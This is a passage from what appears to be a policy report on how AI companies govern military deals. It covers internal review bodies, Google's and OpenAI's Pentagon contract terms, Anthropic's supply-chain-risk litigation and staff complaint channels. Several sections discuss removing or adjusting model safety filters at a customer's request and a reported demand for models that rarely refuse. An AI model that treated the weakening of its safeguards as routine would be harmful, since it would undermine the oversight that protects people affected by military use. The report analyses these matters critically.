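| Decision to proceed or pass the finding upwards | Chief scientist | Two business days |
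| Decision to proceed or correct the deal | Chief executive, if the chief scientist passes it on | No limit given |
| Written explanation of an override | Whoever made it | 30 days |
| Referral to a board committee | Six of the seven members, or five if the finding concerns the use of force | Ten business days |

Under the published rules, a disputed deal could take 24 business days, nearly five weeks, to reach the chief executive, though Turner describes the delay as capped at ten days. The period begins only when the body confirms that it has all the documents. This is still quick for a contract that may last years. If the body raises no objection in time, the deal goes ahead. Contracts for work such as translation or logistics would start immediately and be checked within 15 business days.

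The rules conflict on when leaders must explain an override. One passage bars a non-compliant contract from proceeding until leaders have either begun to correct it or explained the override in writing. Another gives them 30 days to write the explanation. A company in a hurry would rely on the second passage to sign first and explain afterwards.

Once a year, all staff who work on the relevant AI would learn how often leaders had gone ahead despite a finding, at what level, and whether the body still disagreed. They wouldn't learn the contents of the findings. But an employee assigned to a particular deployment could ask for its status at any time, and would hear within ten business days if leaders had overridden a finding. The company could not then require that employee to keep working on the deployment.

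The company could dissolve the body, but only after giving AI staff 30 days' notice, its reasons and a list of unresolved findings. It would have to give the same notice if it cut the body's budget below the original level, left seats empty for more than 30 days or reorganised work out of the body's reach.

### Is advice enough?

The obvious objection to the body is that it could not block a contract. If it had existed when Google considered the Pentagon deal, it should have found that the deal did not comply. The deal plausibly fell under both standards, and it put a general-purpose model on a network that Google cannot monitor. Turner's rules allow only narrow models on such networks, for tasks like translation. Dean, then the chief scientist, or Pichai could still have approved the deal, and most staff might have waited up to a year to see the override in a report. Google signed despite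 its staff's open letter, so having to count an override in an annual report would probably not have stopped it.

Unlike the letter, the finding would have come before signing and from senior colleagues who had read the contract, so management could not have answered that the objectors didn't know the terms. An executive would also have had to reject the finding in writing.

Hassabis doubts that such bodies work. Looking back on DeepMind's failed attempt to negotiate its own governance structure within Google, he said that even a board set up for the purpose would probably fail "when it came to the crunch". Turner replies that an executive who relies on personal influence faces the same pressure, with shares and friendships at stake and no record of what happened. Turner's argument is stronger, because the weakness Hassabis describes is a reason to give a board more power rather than to do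 without one.

The advisory body would also have some power to block company decisions. The company would need its approval to remove or weaken the systems that monitor and suspend a covered deployment. If membership fell below four, new contracts that needed review before signing would have to wait. Four members could therefore hold up a deal by resigning together, at least until the chief scientist replaced them, and they could tell AI staff in general terms why they had left.

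To give management something in return, Turner proposed that a company lawyer attend every deliberation, so that the company could claim legal privilege and keep the findings out of court. This would deny outsiders some of the best evidence of a breach. The protection is also less certain than Turner assumes, because US courts generally ask whether the purpose of a discussion was legal advice, and a lawyer's presence alone doesn't establish that. If the claim failed, a written override would be valuable evidence for anyone suing the company.

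The design's more serious weakness is that it depends on the chief scientist, who appoints the members, can remove them with a written explanation, receives their findings and can overrule them. Turner chose this arrangement because Dean held the post and had publicly backed Anthropic against the Pentagon. Turner thought the chief scientist had to be reasonable only long enough to appoint the members.

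In August 2026 Dean stepped away and Hassabis became chief scientist (Montti, 2026, *Google Chief Scientist Who Helped Build Modern Search And AI Steps Away*). Had Google adopted the framework, the post would have passed to a man who doubted governance boards and had announced the removal of the weapons ban. Turner had planned for a departure by having the chief scientist's authority pass to the body's chair, so Hassabis would not have controlled appointments at first. But the rules don't settle whether a new chief scientist regains that authority, and in the meantime the chair would review findings they had helped to make. Google could also have amended the rules in Hassabis's favour after 30 days' notice.

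Some changes would strengthen the design without giving the body a veto. The company's board could appoint and remove the members, so that executives would not choose who assesses deals they may want. Leaders could report each override to AI staff within days, leaving out classified details. They could also be required to finish the written explanation before signing. Even then, if a customer accepted no conditions, the company would have to refuse the deal or override its reviewers.

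## What the contract with the customer can enforce

Conditions on a deal bind the customer only if they are in the contract. A ban on a particular use achieves little unless the company can also discover a breach and act on it.

### From principle to contract term

A company whose principles rule out mass surveillance can prohibit that use in its sales contract. It can also ask for the right to inspect the customer's records, suspend access or end the agreement, and for control over the model's safety settings, such as filters that block certain requests. Most of these rights are harder to use on a classified network.

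| Term | Who can invoke it | How it works on a classified network |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on use | The company, if the wording creates a duty | The company learns of a breach only if the customer, someone with clearance or a journalist reveals it |
| Audit or inspection | The company, or an auditor both sides accept | Only people with security clearance can look, and secrecy rules may stop them reporting what they find |
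| Suspension | The company, if it negotiated the right | The company can cut off a model it runs itself, but not a copy on the customer's servers |
| Termination | Either side, on the grounds in the contract; the government can often leave without giving a reason | The company must first learn of the breach, and leaving does not undo it |
| Control of safety settings | Whichever side the contract names | A filter can block a use as it happens, and its logs may reveal the attempt if the company can read them |

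Anthropic had only the first of these protections in practice. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes the company's limits on military use of its Claude models as "purely contractual". Once Anthropic had handed the model to the Pentagon or a defence contractor, it could not read prompts, alter the model or shut it down. A monitoring tool on the government version scored prompts for risk, but Anthropic could not see the scores. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) reports that when Bloomberg asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, whether the military had used the company's tools in an airstrike that killed 120 Iranian schoolchildren, he said he did not know. Officers may well obey limits that their department has signed, but Anthropic could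 not check whether they did.

The type of contract determines what a company can do about a breach it discovers. Anthropic's 2025 Pentagon deal was an "other transaction" agreement, a flexible form outside the ordinary procurement rules. Tillipman explains that the statutory process for contract disputes does not cover these agreements, so a company has only the dispute and termination rights it negotiated. Documents that The Intercept obtained by suing the government show that OpenAI's classified deal amended a similar 2025 agreement, so OpenAI probably also has only the rights it negotiated.

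### Google's terms, clause by clause

Google signed its classified deal on 27 April 2026. Bloomberg's *Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work* (2026) reports that a spokesperson described it as an amendment to Google's existing Pentagon contract. Google has not published the text, so the public knows of four important provisions mainly through reporting by the technology news site The Information.

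The Pentagon may use Gemini for "any lawful government purpose". The Pentagon's own lawyers decide what is lawful, at least initially, and US law permits a lot. Legal experts told Nolan that agencies can buy data about Americans from commercial brokers and have AI analyse it, which in practice can amount to mass surveillance.

The parties also agree that the system "is not intended for, and should not be used for" mass surveillance within the United States or autonomous weapons "without appropriate human oversight and control". In a contract, "should not" normally expresses a recommendation, while "shall not" normally creates a duty, and the other side can seek a remedy if it is breached. According to The Decoder, Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the Institute for Law and AI, told reporters that the phrase signals such uses would be unwelcome but does not make them a breach. A court might still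 use the sentence to interpret an ambiguous clause elsewhere in the contract, but that gives Google little protection.

Google could not have fixed the provision by changing one word. The reported text does not define "appropriate" oversight, and Amos Toh of the Brennan Center, a legal policy institute, notes that such oversight need not involve a person between the identification of a target and the order to fire. The qualification may also apply to surveillance, in which case the provision discourages mass surveillance of Americans only when it lacks appropriate oversight.

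The agreement gives Google no right "to control or veto lawful Government operational decision-making". Because the clause covers only lawful decisions, Google could in theory object to an illegal operation. But Google would have to learn of the operation and then show that the Pentagon's lawyers were wrong.

Google must also help adjust its safety settings and filters when the government asks. Bullock reads this as a duty to remove any safeguard that blocks a lawful use. This is the most damaging of the four provisions, because filters are the only control that could work where Google cannot see what officers are doing.

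If an officer asks Gemini to rank people as targets and a filter blocks the request, the Pentagon can ask Google to change the filter. Google could cite the sentence about autonomous weapons, but that sentence imposes no duty on the Pentagon, and Google has agreed that it has no veto. Unless an unpublished clause gives it another option, Google would have to argue that the use is illegal, make the change or break the contract.

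### OpenAI's firmer wording

OpenAI signed its classified deal on 27 February 2026 and published extracts the next day. *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) lists three red lines: mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions. The published clauses are worded as obligations ("will not" and "shall not"), so the Pentagon would breach the contract by violating them, but they prohibit less than the red lines suggest.

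The weapons clause bars the Pentagon from using the system to direct autonomous weapons independently "where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". Where no rule requires human control, the clause prohibits nothing, and the Pentagon writes its own policy. OpenAI says the contract refers to laws and policies as they stand today, so later changes won't loosen it. The published text gives a date for the directive it cites on testing autonomous weapons, but not for the "Department policy" that determines when a human must be in control.

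OpenAI also argues that it supplies the model only through the cloud, and that a fully autonomous weapon would need a model on the device. But a model in the cloud can still choose targets and send them to a connected weapon.

OpenAI improved its surveillance terms after the backlash. The original text barred "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information. Under the amendment it announced on 2 March, the system "shall not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance" of Americans, and the ban covers deliberate tracking with commercially bought data. On paper, this closes the data-broker gap that Google's terms leave open. Tillipman doubts that it restricts the Pentagon much in practice. The ban begins with the words "consistent with applicable laws", and the Pentagon interprets those laws. The word "intentionally" may also mean that the ban doesn't cover surveillance that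 happens as a by-product. An analyst who asks the model to map a foreign network might receive profiles of the Americans in it without having intended to monitor them.

The amendment's legal status was unclear at first, as the parties had not formally signed it when Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported on it on 3 March. Fortune (2026) reported that Katrina Mulligan, OpenAI's head of national security partnerships, said the agreement also barred the Pentagon's intelligence agencies, including the National Security Agency and the Defense Intelligence Agency. But The Intercept (2026) noted that outsiders could not tell whether the contract contained that promise, and that Mulligan had denied any obligation to share its wording. In September an OpenAI spokesperson said the signed agreement reflected the company's three red lines.

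OpenAI's deal differs most from Google's on safety settings. OpenAI says it keeps "full discretion" over them, runs the model itself and has staff with security clearance who work with the military. Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026) contrasts this with Google's promise to adjust its settings on request. If OpenAI's description is accurate, the company could detect and block a prohibited use without waiting for a court. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, told Nolan that Google's deal looked "strictly weaker" on the available evidence. Bullock broadly agreed, but warned that OpenAI had published only a small part of its contract and that other clauses might undermine its assurances.

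The Pentagon also has reason to resist OpenAI's filters. In January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the department to use models "free from usage policy constraints" that might limit lawful military uses. Tillipman asks which provision would prevail if a filter blocked a use that the lawful-use clause allows, and the published extracts don't settle this. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff he hoped its models would be good enough that the government would work with the company "even if our safety stack annoys them". This leverage is commercial, and OpenAI would lose it if a rival's model were as good and refused less.

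The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) describes a contract document that called for OpenAI models with "minimal refusal rates". A government lawyer confirmed that it was the signed version, then withdrew that confirmation. OpenAI and the Pentagon both say it was a draft, and OpenAI says it rejected the language. Their account is plausible, but the public cannot check it because the government redacted the corresponding passage in the February agreement. It also redacted the entire "System Oversight" section, which may contain the protections OpenAI describes.

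OpenAI says it could end the contract if the Pentagon broke the terms. That may be difficult in wartime. Tillipman cites a Washington Post report that if Anthropic had told the military to stop using Claude, the administration would have used government powers to keep using it until a replacement was ready.

### What refusal cost Anthropic

US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. The terms for the Pentagon allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. With those limits in place, the Pentagon gave Anthropic top-secret clearance after 18 months of vetting.

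In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to replace all its restrictions with permission for "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept the two prohibitions. Amodei argued by email that Claude could not yet conduct autonomous warfare reliably, and that surveillance law did not account for what AI makes possible. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

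On 24 February 2026 Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. He said he would otherwise designate it a supply chain risk, a label meant for suppliers through which an adversary might sabotage military systems. He also raised the possibility of using the Defense Production Act to force Anthropic to supply Claude without restrictions, on the grounds that it was essential to national security. Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. The formal designation followed in early March. A day after Hegseth signed it, Emil Michael, the official who had called Anthropic an "unacceptable national security threat" in a memo, emailed Amodei a new draft contract and wrote that they were "very close here".

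Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two statutes. In the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Judge Rita Lin suspended the measures on 26 March and ruled against the government on 27 August. She held that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism, denied the company a fair process and exceeded its powers under the first statute. Anthropic lost a separate claim about the limits of presidential power. Lin stressed that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier.

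The federal appeals court in Washington reached a different result under the second statute, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act. It refused to suspend the designation in April and upheld it by two votes to one on 25 September. Huamani's *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026) quotes the majority's view that the Pentagon "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to block work the Pentagon considered authorised. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that the majority found "ample support" for a national security risk.

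Lin had been sceptical of the same fear. The government first told her that Anthropic might disable Claude during an operation. When the evidence showed that Anthropic could not do this, the government argued instead that the company might tamper with a future version. Lin found no evidence that it would, and noted that the Pentagon tests each new model before use. The appeals majority was more willing to accept that a supplier who disputes how the military may use a model might also design it to refuse. At the hearing in May, the two judges who later formed the majority had dwelt on how unpredictable AI models are, according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

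The appeals ruling lets the Pentagon keep removing Claude from its systems and bar Claude from defence work, but it leaves in place Lin's judgment against the wider boycott. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which was still open in mid-November (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). Anthropic argues that the decision exposes US companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely because the full court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

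Before Lin suspended the measures, more than a hundred business customers had raised concerns with Anthropic, and a partner with a multimillion-dollar annual contract had switched to a competitor for its work with a federal agency. Anthropic estimated that the full measures would cost it 50–100% of its revenue from defence contractors and related customers, and cut its total 2026 revenue by billions of dollars. The actual damage was smaller. The government pointed out that Anthropic's valuation had risen, although Lin attributed the company's continued health to her injunction. Agencies wanted its next model, Mythos, and by April the National Security Agency was reportedly using it. A company with a product in less demand and less money for lawyers could not count on the same outcome. Google saw what happened to Anthropic and signed its own deal two months later.

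### Two contracts with Israel

Microsoft has enforced its terms against a military customer after signing a contract. In August 2025 the Guardian and two Israeli outlets, +972 Magazine and Local Call, reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's Azure cloud. Microsoft's terms of service prohibit using its technology for mass surveillance of civilians. On 25 September Microsoft said that a review had found evidence supporting parts of the report, and that the company had disabled some cloud storage and AI services for a unit of Israel's defence ministry.

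Microsoft said it had not read the customer's data and had relied on its own business records, such as accounts and emails. Those records had existed all along, but an earlier review, published in May, found no evidence that the ministry had broken Microsoft's terms, and Microsoft acted only after journalists told it what to look for. It could then act quickly because it ran the servers and did not need a court's permission. The effect was limited because the unit had reportedly already moved the recordings elsewhere and Microsoft continued other work for Israel. The story would have been much harder for journalists to get on a classified American network.

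Google and Amazon may have given up the power that Microsoft used. Under Project Nimbus, a contract worth about $1.2 billion that they won in 2021, they supply cloud services to the Israeli government, including its military. An Israeli finance ministry lawyer said in 2021 that the terms prevent the companies from shutting down services in response to boycott pressure or denying them to particular government bodies. In October 2025 the Guardian reported on leaked documents indicating that the companies may not restrict Israel's use of their products, even if that use breaks their terms of service. Google has said that its usage policies apply to Nimbus and that the contract is not aimed at highly sensitive or classified military work. If the reported terms are accurate, Google could owe damages for enforcing those policies.

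### Who should decide lawful military use?

The Pentagon's case against restrictions like Anthropic's is partly about democracy. Voters can elect and replace the president, who commands the armed forces, but not the executives of an AI company. If every supplier set its own rules, commanders would have to work under many different private policies. Michael told the court that in December 2025 Anthropic's leaders had suggested that the Pentagon call them in real time to request an exception to a red line. An officer in the middle of an operation could reasonably find that intolerable.

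Thayer (2026) argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, a statement from the America First Policy Institute, that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when a critical supplier reserves control over lawful uses. Some critics of military AI also object to corporate control. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, told The Intercept it was "a worrying development" that private corporations could decide matters of warfare that are the state's responsibility.

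Anthropic's defenders can answer that a contractual limit is not a veto, because the Pentagon could read the terms before signing and buy from someone else, and Anthropic had no means of stopping an operation. This rebuts the charge that Anthropic wanted to run the military. It is less persuasive against the proposal for real-time exceptions, and it would be weaker still if every capable supplier insisted on the same limits, because the Pentagon could not then avoid them by switching suppliers.

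Deferring to the Pentagon is also different from deferring to elected government as a whole. Congress has not written rules for most of these uses, so "lawful" often means whatever the department's own lawyers think old statutes don't prohibit. Tillipman accepts that vendors shouldn't settle surveillance and targeting policy, but she thinks it shouldn't be settled through secret bargaining with the Pentagon either. She thinks Congress and the courts should decide. Until they do, a company's limits may be the only ones that go beyond existing law.

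Suppliers also know how their products fail. A manufacturer can say that an engine is unsafe above a certain temperature without being accused of usurping military command. Anthropic's objection to autonomous weapons was largely technical in the same way, and it should lapse if testing shows that a later model is reliable enough. Its objection to mass surveillance was also partly technical, but rested mainly on a judgement about liberty, on which an AI company has no special authority. The company is still free, like any other, not to sell. Thayer accepts that a company may decline the government's business, so the democratic argument does not oblige anyone to sign an any-lawful-use contract.

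## How an internal complaint is handled

An employee who thinks a signed deal breaks the company's principles can complain to management or through an official reporting channel, alone or with colleagues. Most of these channels were designed to deal with harassment, fraud and leaks, and are poorly suited to complaints about a deal.

### From report to appeal

Suppose one employee reports a manager for faking expenses, and another uses the same web form to report that a military contract breaches the company's AI principles. The first can attach receipts, but the second may have only press reports and a colleague's summary, because few staff can read the contract. The company should acknowledge both reports, which proves that they arrived and sets the date from which any deadline runs.

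Someone then triages the complaint by deciding what kind it is and who should handle it. The report about expenses goes to an investigator, but the one about the contract may go no further, because the person triaging it can class it as disagreement with a business decision.

If the company investigates, the investigator should be independent of the people who made the decision. This is easy to arrange for an expenses claim but harder for a large military contract, which has usually passed through the legal department, the sales division and often the chief executive. The compliance staff who would investigate work for the same management. Only board members who played no part in the approval, or an outsider reporting to them, would be clearly independent.

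The investigator then has to reach a finding. In the expenses case, that means settling disputed facts under a clear rule. In the contract case, everyone may agree on what the company signed but disagree about what the principle means. Compliance investigators are used to establishing facts, but they seldom have the authority to interpret a company's public promises.

Remedies differ too. A company can discipline a manager without disrupting its business, but to fix a deal that breaches a principle, it would have to renegotiate or withdraw from the contract, which only senior executives can do. Finally, the company should tell the employee the outcome and the reasons, and allow an appeal to someone who didn't make the finding. If the contract is secret, some of the reasons may be too.

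### OpenAI's two routes

OpenAI (2026) sets out separate routes for misconduct and for AI safety concerns in its *Raising Concerns Policy*, which it revised in January.

OpenAI aims to acknowledge a report of misconduct within two business days. After a check for conflicts of interest, an investigation team gathers documents, interviews those involved and tries to determine whether anyone broke the law or company policy. The investigator discusses the findings with departments such as HR, then agrees on the outcome with "the appropriate manager". Unless there are extenuating circumstances, the employee who made the report gets an update within 30 days of making it.

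For an AI safety concern, the compliance team consults experts to check whether "the right decision makers" are deciding, or have decided, with enough information. It may conclude that the appropriate people have made a business or policy decision, or it may pass the concern to senior leaders, an internal safety advisory group or the board's Safety and Security Committee. OpenAI says this review is not a formal investigation. It promises to tell the employee when the review ends, but the two-day and 30-day limits appear only in the rules on misconduct.

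An OpenAI employee might have argued in March 2026 that the Pentagon agreement allowed surveillance that the company's red lines rule out. To use the misconduct route, the employee would have to allege that someone broke the law or intentionally violated an OpenAI policy on the safe development, testing or use of AI. OpenAI could reply that red lines in a blog post are not an internal policy, and that executives who believed the contract complied with them did not violate them intentionally. The safety route would cover the complaint, because it accepts any good-faith concern that OpenAI's products could harm society. But if Altman approved the deal after hearing from lawyers and safety staff, the compliance team could find that the right person decided with enough information, without ruling on whether the deal crosses the red line.

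OpenAI's reason for this design is that people can disagree about safety in good faith, and that disagreement alone doesn't mean something has gone wrong. A compliance officer who could reopen every contested decision would in effect be running the company. This reasoning is a good answer to an employee who thinks a deal is unwise, but a worse one to an employee who thinks it contradicts a sentence the company published, because someone could settle that question by comparing the contract with the sentence. A company could give a reasoned reply to anyone who cites a specific principle and a specific contract term, and a lighter review to everyone else.

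### The other companies' channels

| Company | Does the channel cover breaches of the company's own policies? | Who receives reports | Route to the board | Anonymous reports | Published deadlines |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Yes, as misconduct if intentional, otherwise as a safety concern | Managers, Compliance, HR, Legal or a hotline | Compliance may escalate serious cases | Yes, with replies through the hotline | Two business days and 30 days, for misconduct only |
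| Anthropic | The published procedure covers only the Responsible Scaling Policy; an unpublished one covers company policies | The officer responsible for the scaling policy, in the first published version | No separate channel for complaints about executives, by the Future of Life Institute's scoring | Yes, with replies | None |
| Google | Yes, "any other Google policy" | Managers, HR, the ethics team or a helpline | Staff can write to the Audit Committee about misconduct by top executives | Yes, but the reporter must check back for replies | None |
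| Microsoft | Yes, including policies on how it develops and deploys technology | A central team | None stated on its reporting page | Yes, where local law permits | None |
| Meta | Yes, by its own account; the full policy is unpublished | Compliance and legal staff; AI executives under a planned procedure | No separate channel for complaints about executives, by the Future of Life Institute's scoring | Yes, under the planned procedure | None |

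All five companies forbid retaliation against staff who report in good faith.

Microsoft's channel comes closest to fitting a complaint about a deal. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, announced a new category of report called "Trusted Technology Review" in November 2025, about six weeks after the company cut off services to an Israeli military unit. According to Smith's memo, which GeekWire published in full, staff can use it to report practices that they believe may violate company policies on developing and deploying technology. They do not have to allege that anyone broke the law. For example, an employee who learned that a customer was storing intercepted phone calls could report a breach of Microsoft's rule against mass surveillance.

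But Smith promised only that Microsoft would "follow up", and did not give a deadline or say who would decide. Employees had protested for months before the Guardian reported on the intercepted calls, so Microsoft had been warned. Smith also announced work on the reviews Microsoft conducts before it signs contracts with human rights risks. That may matter more, since complaints usually come after signing. Microsoft does at least let people check the status of their reports online. *Speaking up*, its general guidance on reporting, tells staff that they don't need to be sure something is wrong before they raise a concern.

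Anthropic's published procedure is narrower. It covers possible violations of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, and an objection to an arms sale would normally fall outside that policy. In March 2026, Anthropic added reporting channels and a way to ask informally whether something might violate the policy. In a survey for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), Anthropic wrote that a separate internal policy covers violations of law, company policies and its own standards. An employee who thought a deal broke Anthropic's limits on military use would probably have to rely on that internal policy, which outsiders cannot read. Staff can also suggest safety improvements in a general forum, according to Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments*.

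AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025) describes the first version that Anthropic published. It is an assessment by the AI Whistleblower Initiative, a nonprofit project that supports insiders at AI companies. Under that version, reports about the scaling policy went to the officer responsible for it, then co-founder Jared Kaplan, and reports about that officer went to the company's president. Kaplan would have understood the technical questions better than almost anyone. But the officer also proposes changes to the scaling policy, and might be slow to find that the company had breached it.

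In its code of conduct, Google invites staff to use a helpline to report suspected violations of the code "or any other Google policy". Google could argue that its AI Principles are a statement of aims and not a policy in this sense, but an answer Google DeepMind gave in a survey for the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing policies* (2025) makes that harder. Asked which concerns its whistleblowing policy covers, Google DeepMind selected an option that includes "discrepancies between public claims and internal practices", which comes close to describing a complaint that a deal breaks published principles. Google DeepMind reported no changes in 2026, when Anthropic and Meta chose the same option but OpenAI did not.

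Google's detailed policies are internal, so outsiders can't tell how the company applies that answer. Alphabet warns on the helpline's web page that it cannot contact anonymous reporters, who must check back themselves for a reply. The code lets staff write to Alphabet's Audit Committee, by post, about misconduct by the chief executive and other top executives. That would help an employee who alleged bribery, but it may not help one who objected to a lawful contract, because approving such a contract isn't obviously misconduct.

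Meta summarises its policy in its code of conduct and keeps the full text internal. It told the Future of Life Institute in 2026 that it was developing another procedure for breaches of its frontier safety framework and for catastrophic dangers. Under that procedure, every report would eventually reach Meta's chief AI officer, who is in charge of the work that staff would be complaining about.

### How outsiders rate the policies

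The Future of Life Institute scored nine companies' policies from 0 to 10 on 29 items, which it drew mainly from an international standard on whistleblowing, business guidelines and EU law. It relied on published documents and survey answers, and gave 0 where it found no information. It did not rate Microsoft. The four highest scorers were:

| Group of items | Anthropic | Google | OpenAI | Meta |
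|---|---|---|---|---|
| Channels and coverage | 8 | 6 | 8 | 7 |
| Protection of reporters | 7 | 8 | 7 | 6 |
| Investigation | 3 | 5 | 6 | 2 |
| Oversight of the system | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| AI safety provisions | 10 | 9 | 6 | 8 |
| Overall | 5.7 | 5.6 | 5.4 | 4.7 |

Elon Musk's company xAI scored 1.0, and the other four companies scored 0.5 or less.

Anthropic's narrow lead comes from full marks on AI safety provisions, such as protecting people who report breaches of its scaling policy. It scored nothing for acknowledging reports within seven days or for giving feedback within three months. The investigation scores matter more to an employee who mainly wants an answer, and OpenAI leads on those because of its deadlines. But its score overstates how well it handles a complaint about a deal, because the deadlines apply to the misconduct route.

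Some of the scores are doubtful. The Institute gave OpenAI 0 for anonymous two-way communication, although OpenAI's policy describes a hotline that provides it. It gave Google 0 for prompt acknowledgement and 2 for feedback. Yet in what appears to be Google DeepMind's answer to the 2025 survey, the company promised acknowledgement within seven days, an update within 30 and an outcome within 90. If the company missed those deadlines, staff could take the complaint to regulators. The Institute may have discounted this promise because it could not check it against a published policy.

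The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI) compared the 2024 edition of OpenAI's policy on raising concerns with EU law and with principles from the anti-corruption group Transparency International, consulted whistleblowing specialists, and sent OpenAI 13 recommendations. AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) reports that the new edition wholly or partly met eight of them, including three of the five that AIWI considered critical. OpenAI said it had begun its revision before it received the recommendations.

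AIWI found no appeal process and no direct route to the Safety and Security Committee for an employee who disagrees with an outcome. It also found no separate process for complaints about senior leaders, although the Future of Life Institute gave OpenAI full marks for this, probably because OpenAI had told it that staff can report to a board member. Employees can use that option only if they know about it, so the policy should include it. On appeals, the Institute gave Google 5 out of 10 and every other company 0.

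Neither assessment shows how well the channels work. The Future of Life Institute notes that large companies such as Microsoft and Siemens publish annual whistleblowing statistics, but it gave all nine AI companies 0 for measuring how well their systems work. A useful report would state how many complaints the company received about its own principles, what share it upheld and how long it took to reply. Anthropic has promised to monitor and review its procedure, which AIWI describes as a first among frontier AI companies, but it has not committed to publishing regular results.

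### Legal duties to reply

AIWI warns that internal policies generally don't give staff enforceable rights, because US technology companies' employment contracts typically preserve management's discretion. If OpenAI misses its own 30-day deadline, it has usually only broken another voluntary commitment. Two laws impose binding requirements, but neither covers most complaints about broken principles.

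The EU's Whistleblower Directive of 2019 requires companies with at least 50 workers to acknowledge an internal report within seven days. They then have up to three months to tell the reporter what they have done or plan to do, and why. They don't have to agree with the complaint. The EU appendix to OpenAI's policy lists former employees, job applicants, contractors, shareholders and volunteers among the people the directive covers.

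However, the complaint must concern a breach of EU law in fields such as product safety, data protection, public procurement or consumer protection, unless national law covers more. Claiming only that the company broke its own promise is not enough. An employee in Dublin could instead argue that a surveillance contract involves unlawful use of personal data, or that the company misled consumers by publishing a principle it did not follow.

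California's SB 53 requires the largest AI developers to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and to send the person who made a report monthly updates on the status of the investigation and the company's response. Companies must also brief their officers and directors on these reports every quarter. According to the Future of Life Institute, Illinois's SB 315 has a matching requirement for a channel and monthly updates.

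The California law covers only employees whose job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, so a salesperson who had read a worrying contract would not normally be covered. AIWI notes that OpenAI lets all its staff use its anonymous channel, and takes this as a sign that the company regards them all as covered. That reading is generous, because a company can let everyone use a channel even if the law requires it to give monthly updates to only a few of them. OpenAI's policy does not promise monthly updates or quarterly reports to directors, though the company may provide both.

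A complaint also qualifies only if the employee believes in good faith that the company has broken SB 53 or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. A complaint that a company ignored its safety framework qualifies, because that breaks SB 53, but a complaint that it ignored its AI principles qualifies only if it also involves a catastrophic risk. SB 53 excludes lawful federal government activity from its definition of catastrophic risk, so an employee objecting to a Pentagon deal would have to point to a danger from unlawful use, even though the contract permits only lawful use.

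Google DeepMind is based in London, and Britain left the EU without adopting the directive. A researcher there who complained in April 2026 that the Pentagon deal broke Google's AI Principles therefore had no statutory deadline to rely on. Any deadline that applied would have been in Google's unpublished policies.

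## What follows when the company does not answer

A company with no deadline for answering a complaint can leave it unanswered for as long as it likes. An employee who writes that a deal breaks a principle wants to know whether the company agrees and, if it doesn't, why. A company that replies at length without saying so has still not answered the complaint.

| Form of non-response | What happens | What the employee still doesn't know |
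|---|---|---|
| No reply | Nobody writes back | Whether anyone read the complaint |
| Acknowledgement without a decision | Someone confirms receipt, and nothing follows | Whether anyone will decide, and when |
| Referral without an outcome | A senior person passes the complaint to others, who never report back | Who is responsible for it now |
| A statement that avoids the question | Management discusses the subject but not the alleged breach | Whether the company rejects the complaint or never considered it |
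| Suppression | Managers refuse to discuss the complaint or remove posts about it | How many colleagues share the concern |

### The 2024 letter

Nearly 200 people at Google DeepMind, about 5% of its staff, signed a letter dated 16 May 2024 about Google's contracts with military organisations. Google's 2018 bans on weapons and surveillance were still in force, and the signatories argued that any involvement with militaries and weapons manufacturing went against the AI Principles. According to TIME, which reviewed a copy, they asked DeepMind's leaders to investigate claims that militaries and arms makers used Google's cloud, end military users' access to DeepMind technology, and set up a body to prevent such customers from gaining access in future.

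DeepMind's chief operating officer, Lila Ibrahim, gave a partial response at a staff meeting in June. She told employees that DeepMind would not design or deploy AI for weapons or mass surveillance, and that Google's terms of service legally bound its cloud customers. TIME's account of the meeting relies on notes. Three months after the letter, four people told the magazine that Google had met none of the requests, and one said staff had received "no meaningful response from leadership".

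That verdict is a little harsh, because Ibrahim did give a reason for doing nothing, which was that existing rules already dealt with the problem. But the signatories had asked how customers were using the technology, and she spoke mainly about what DeepMind itself would build. Her point about the terms of service would have answered the complaint if Google could check that customers obeyed them. Several Google workers told TIME that, for privacy reasons, the company had little insight into how governments used its cloud.

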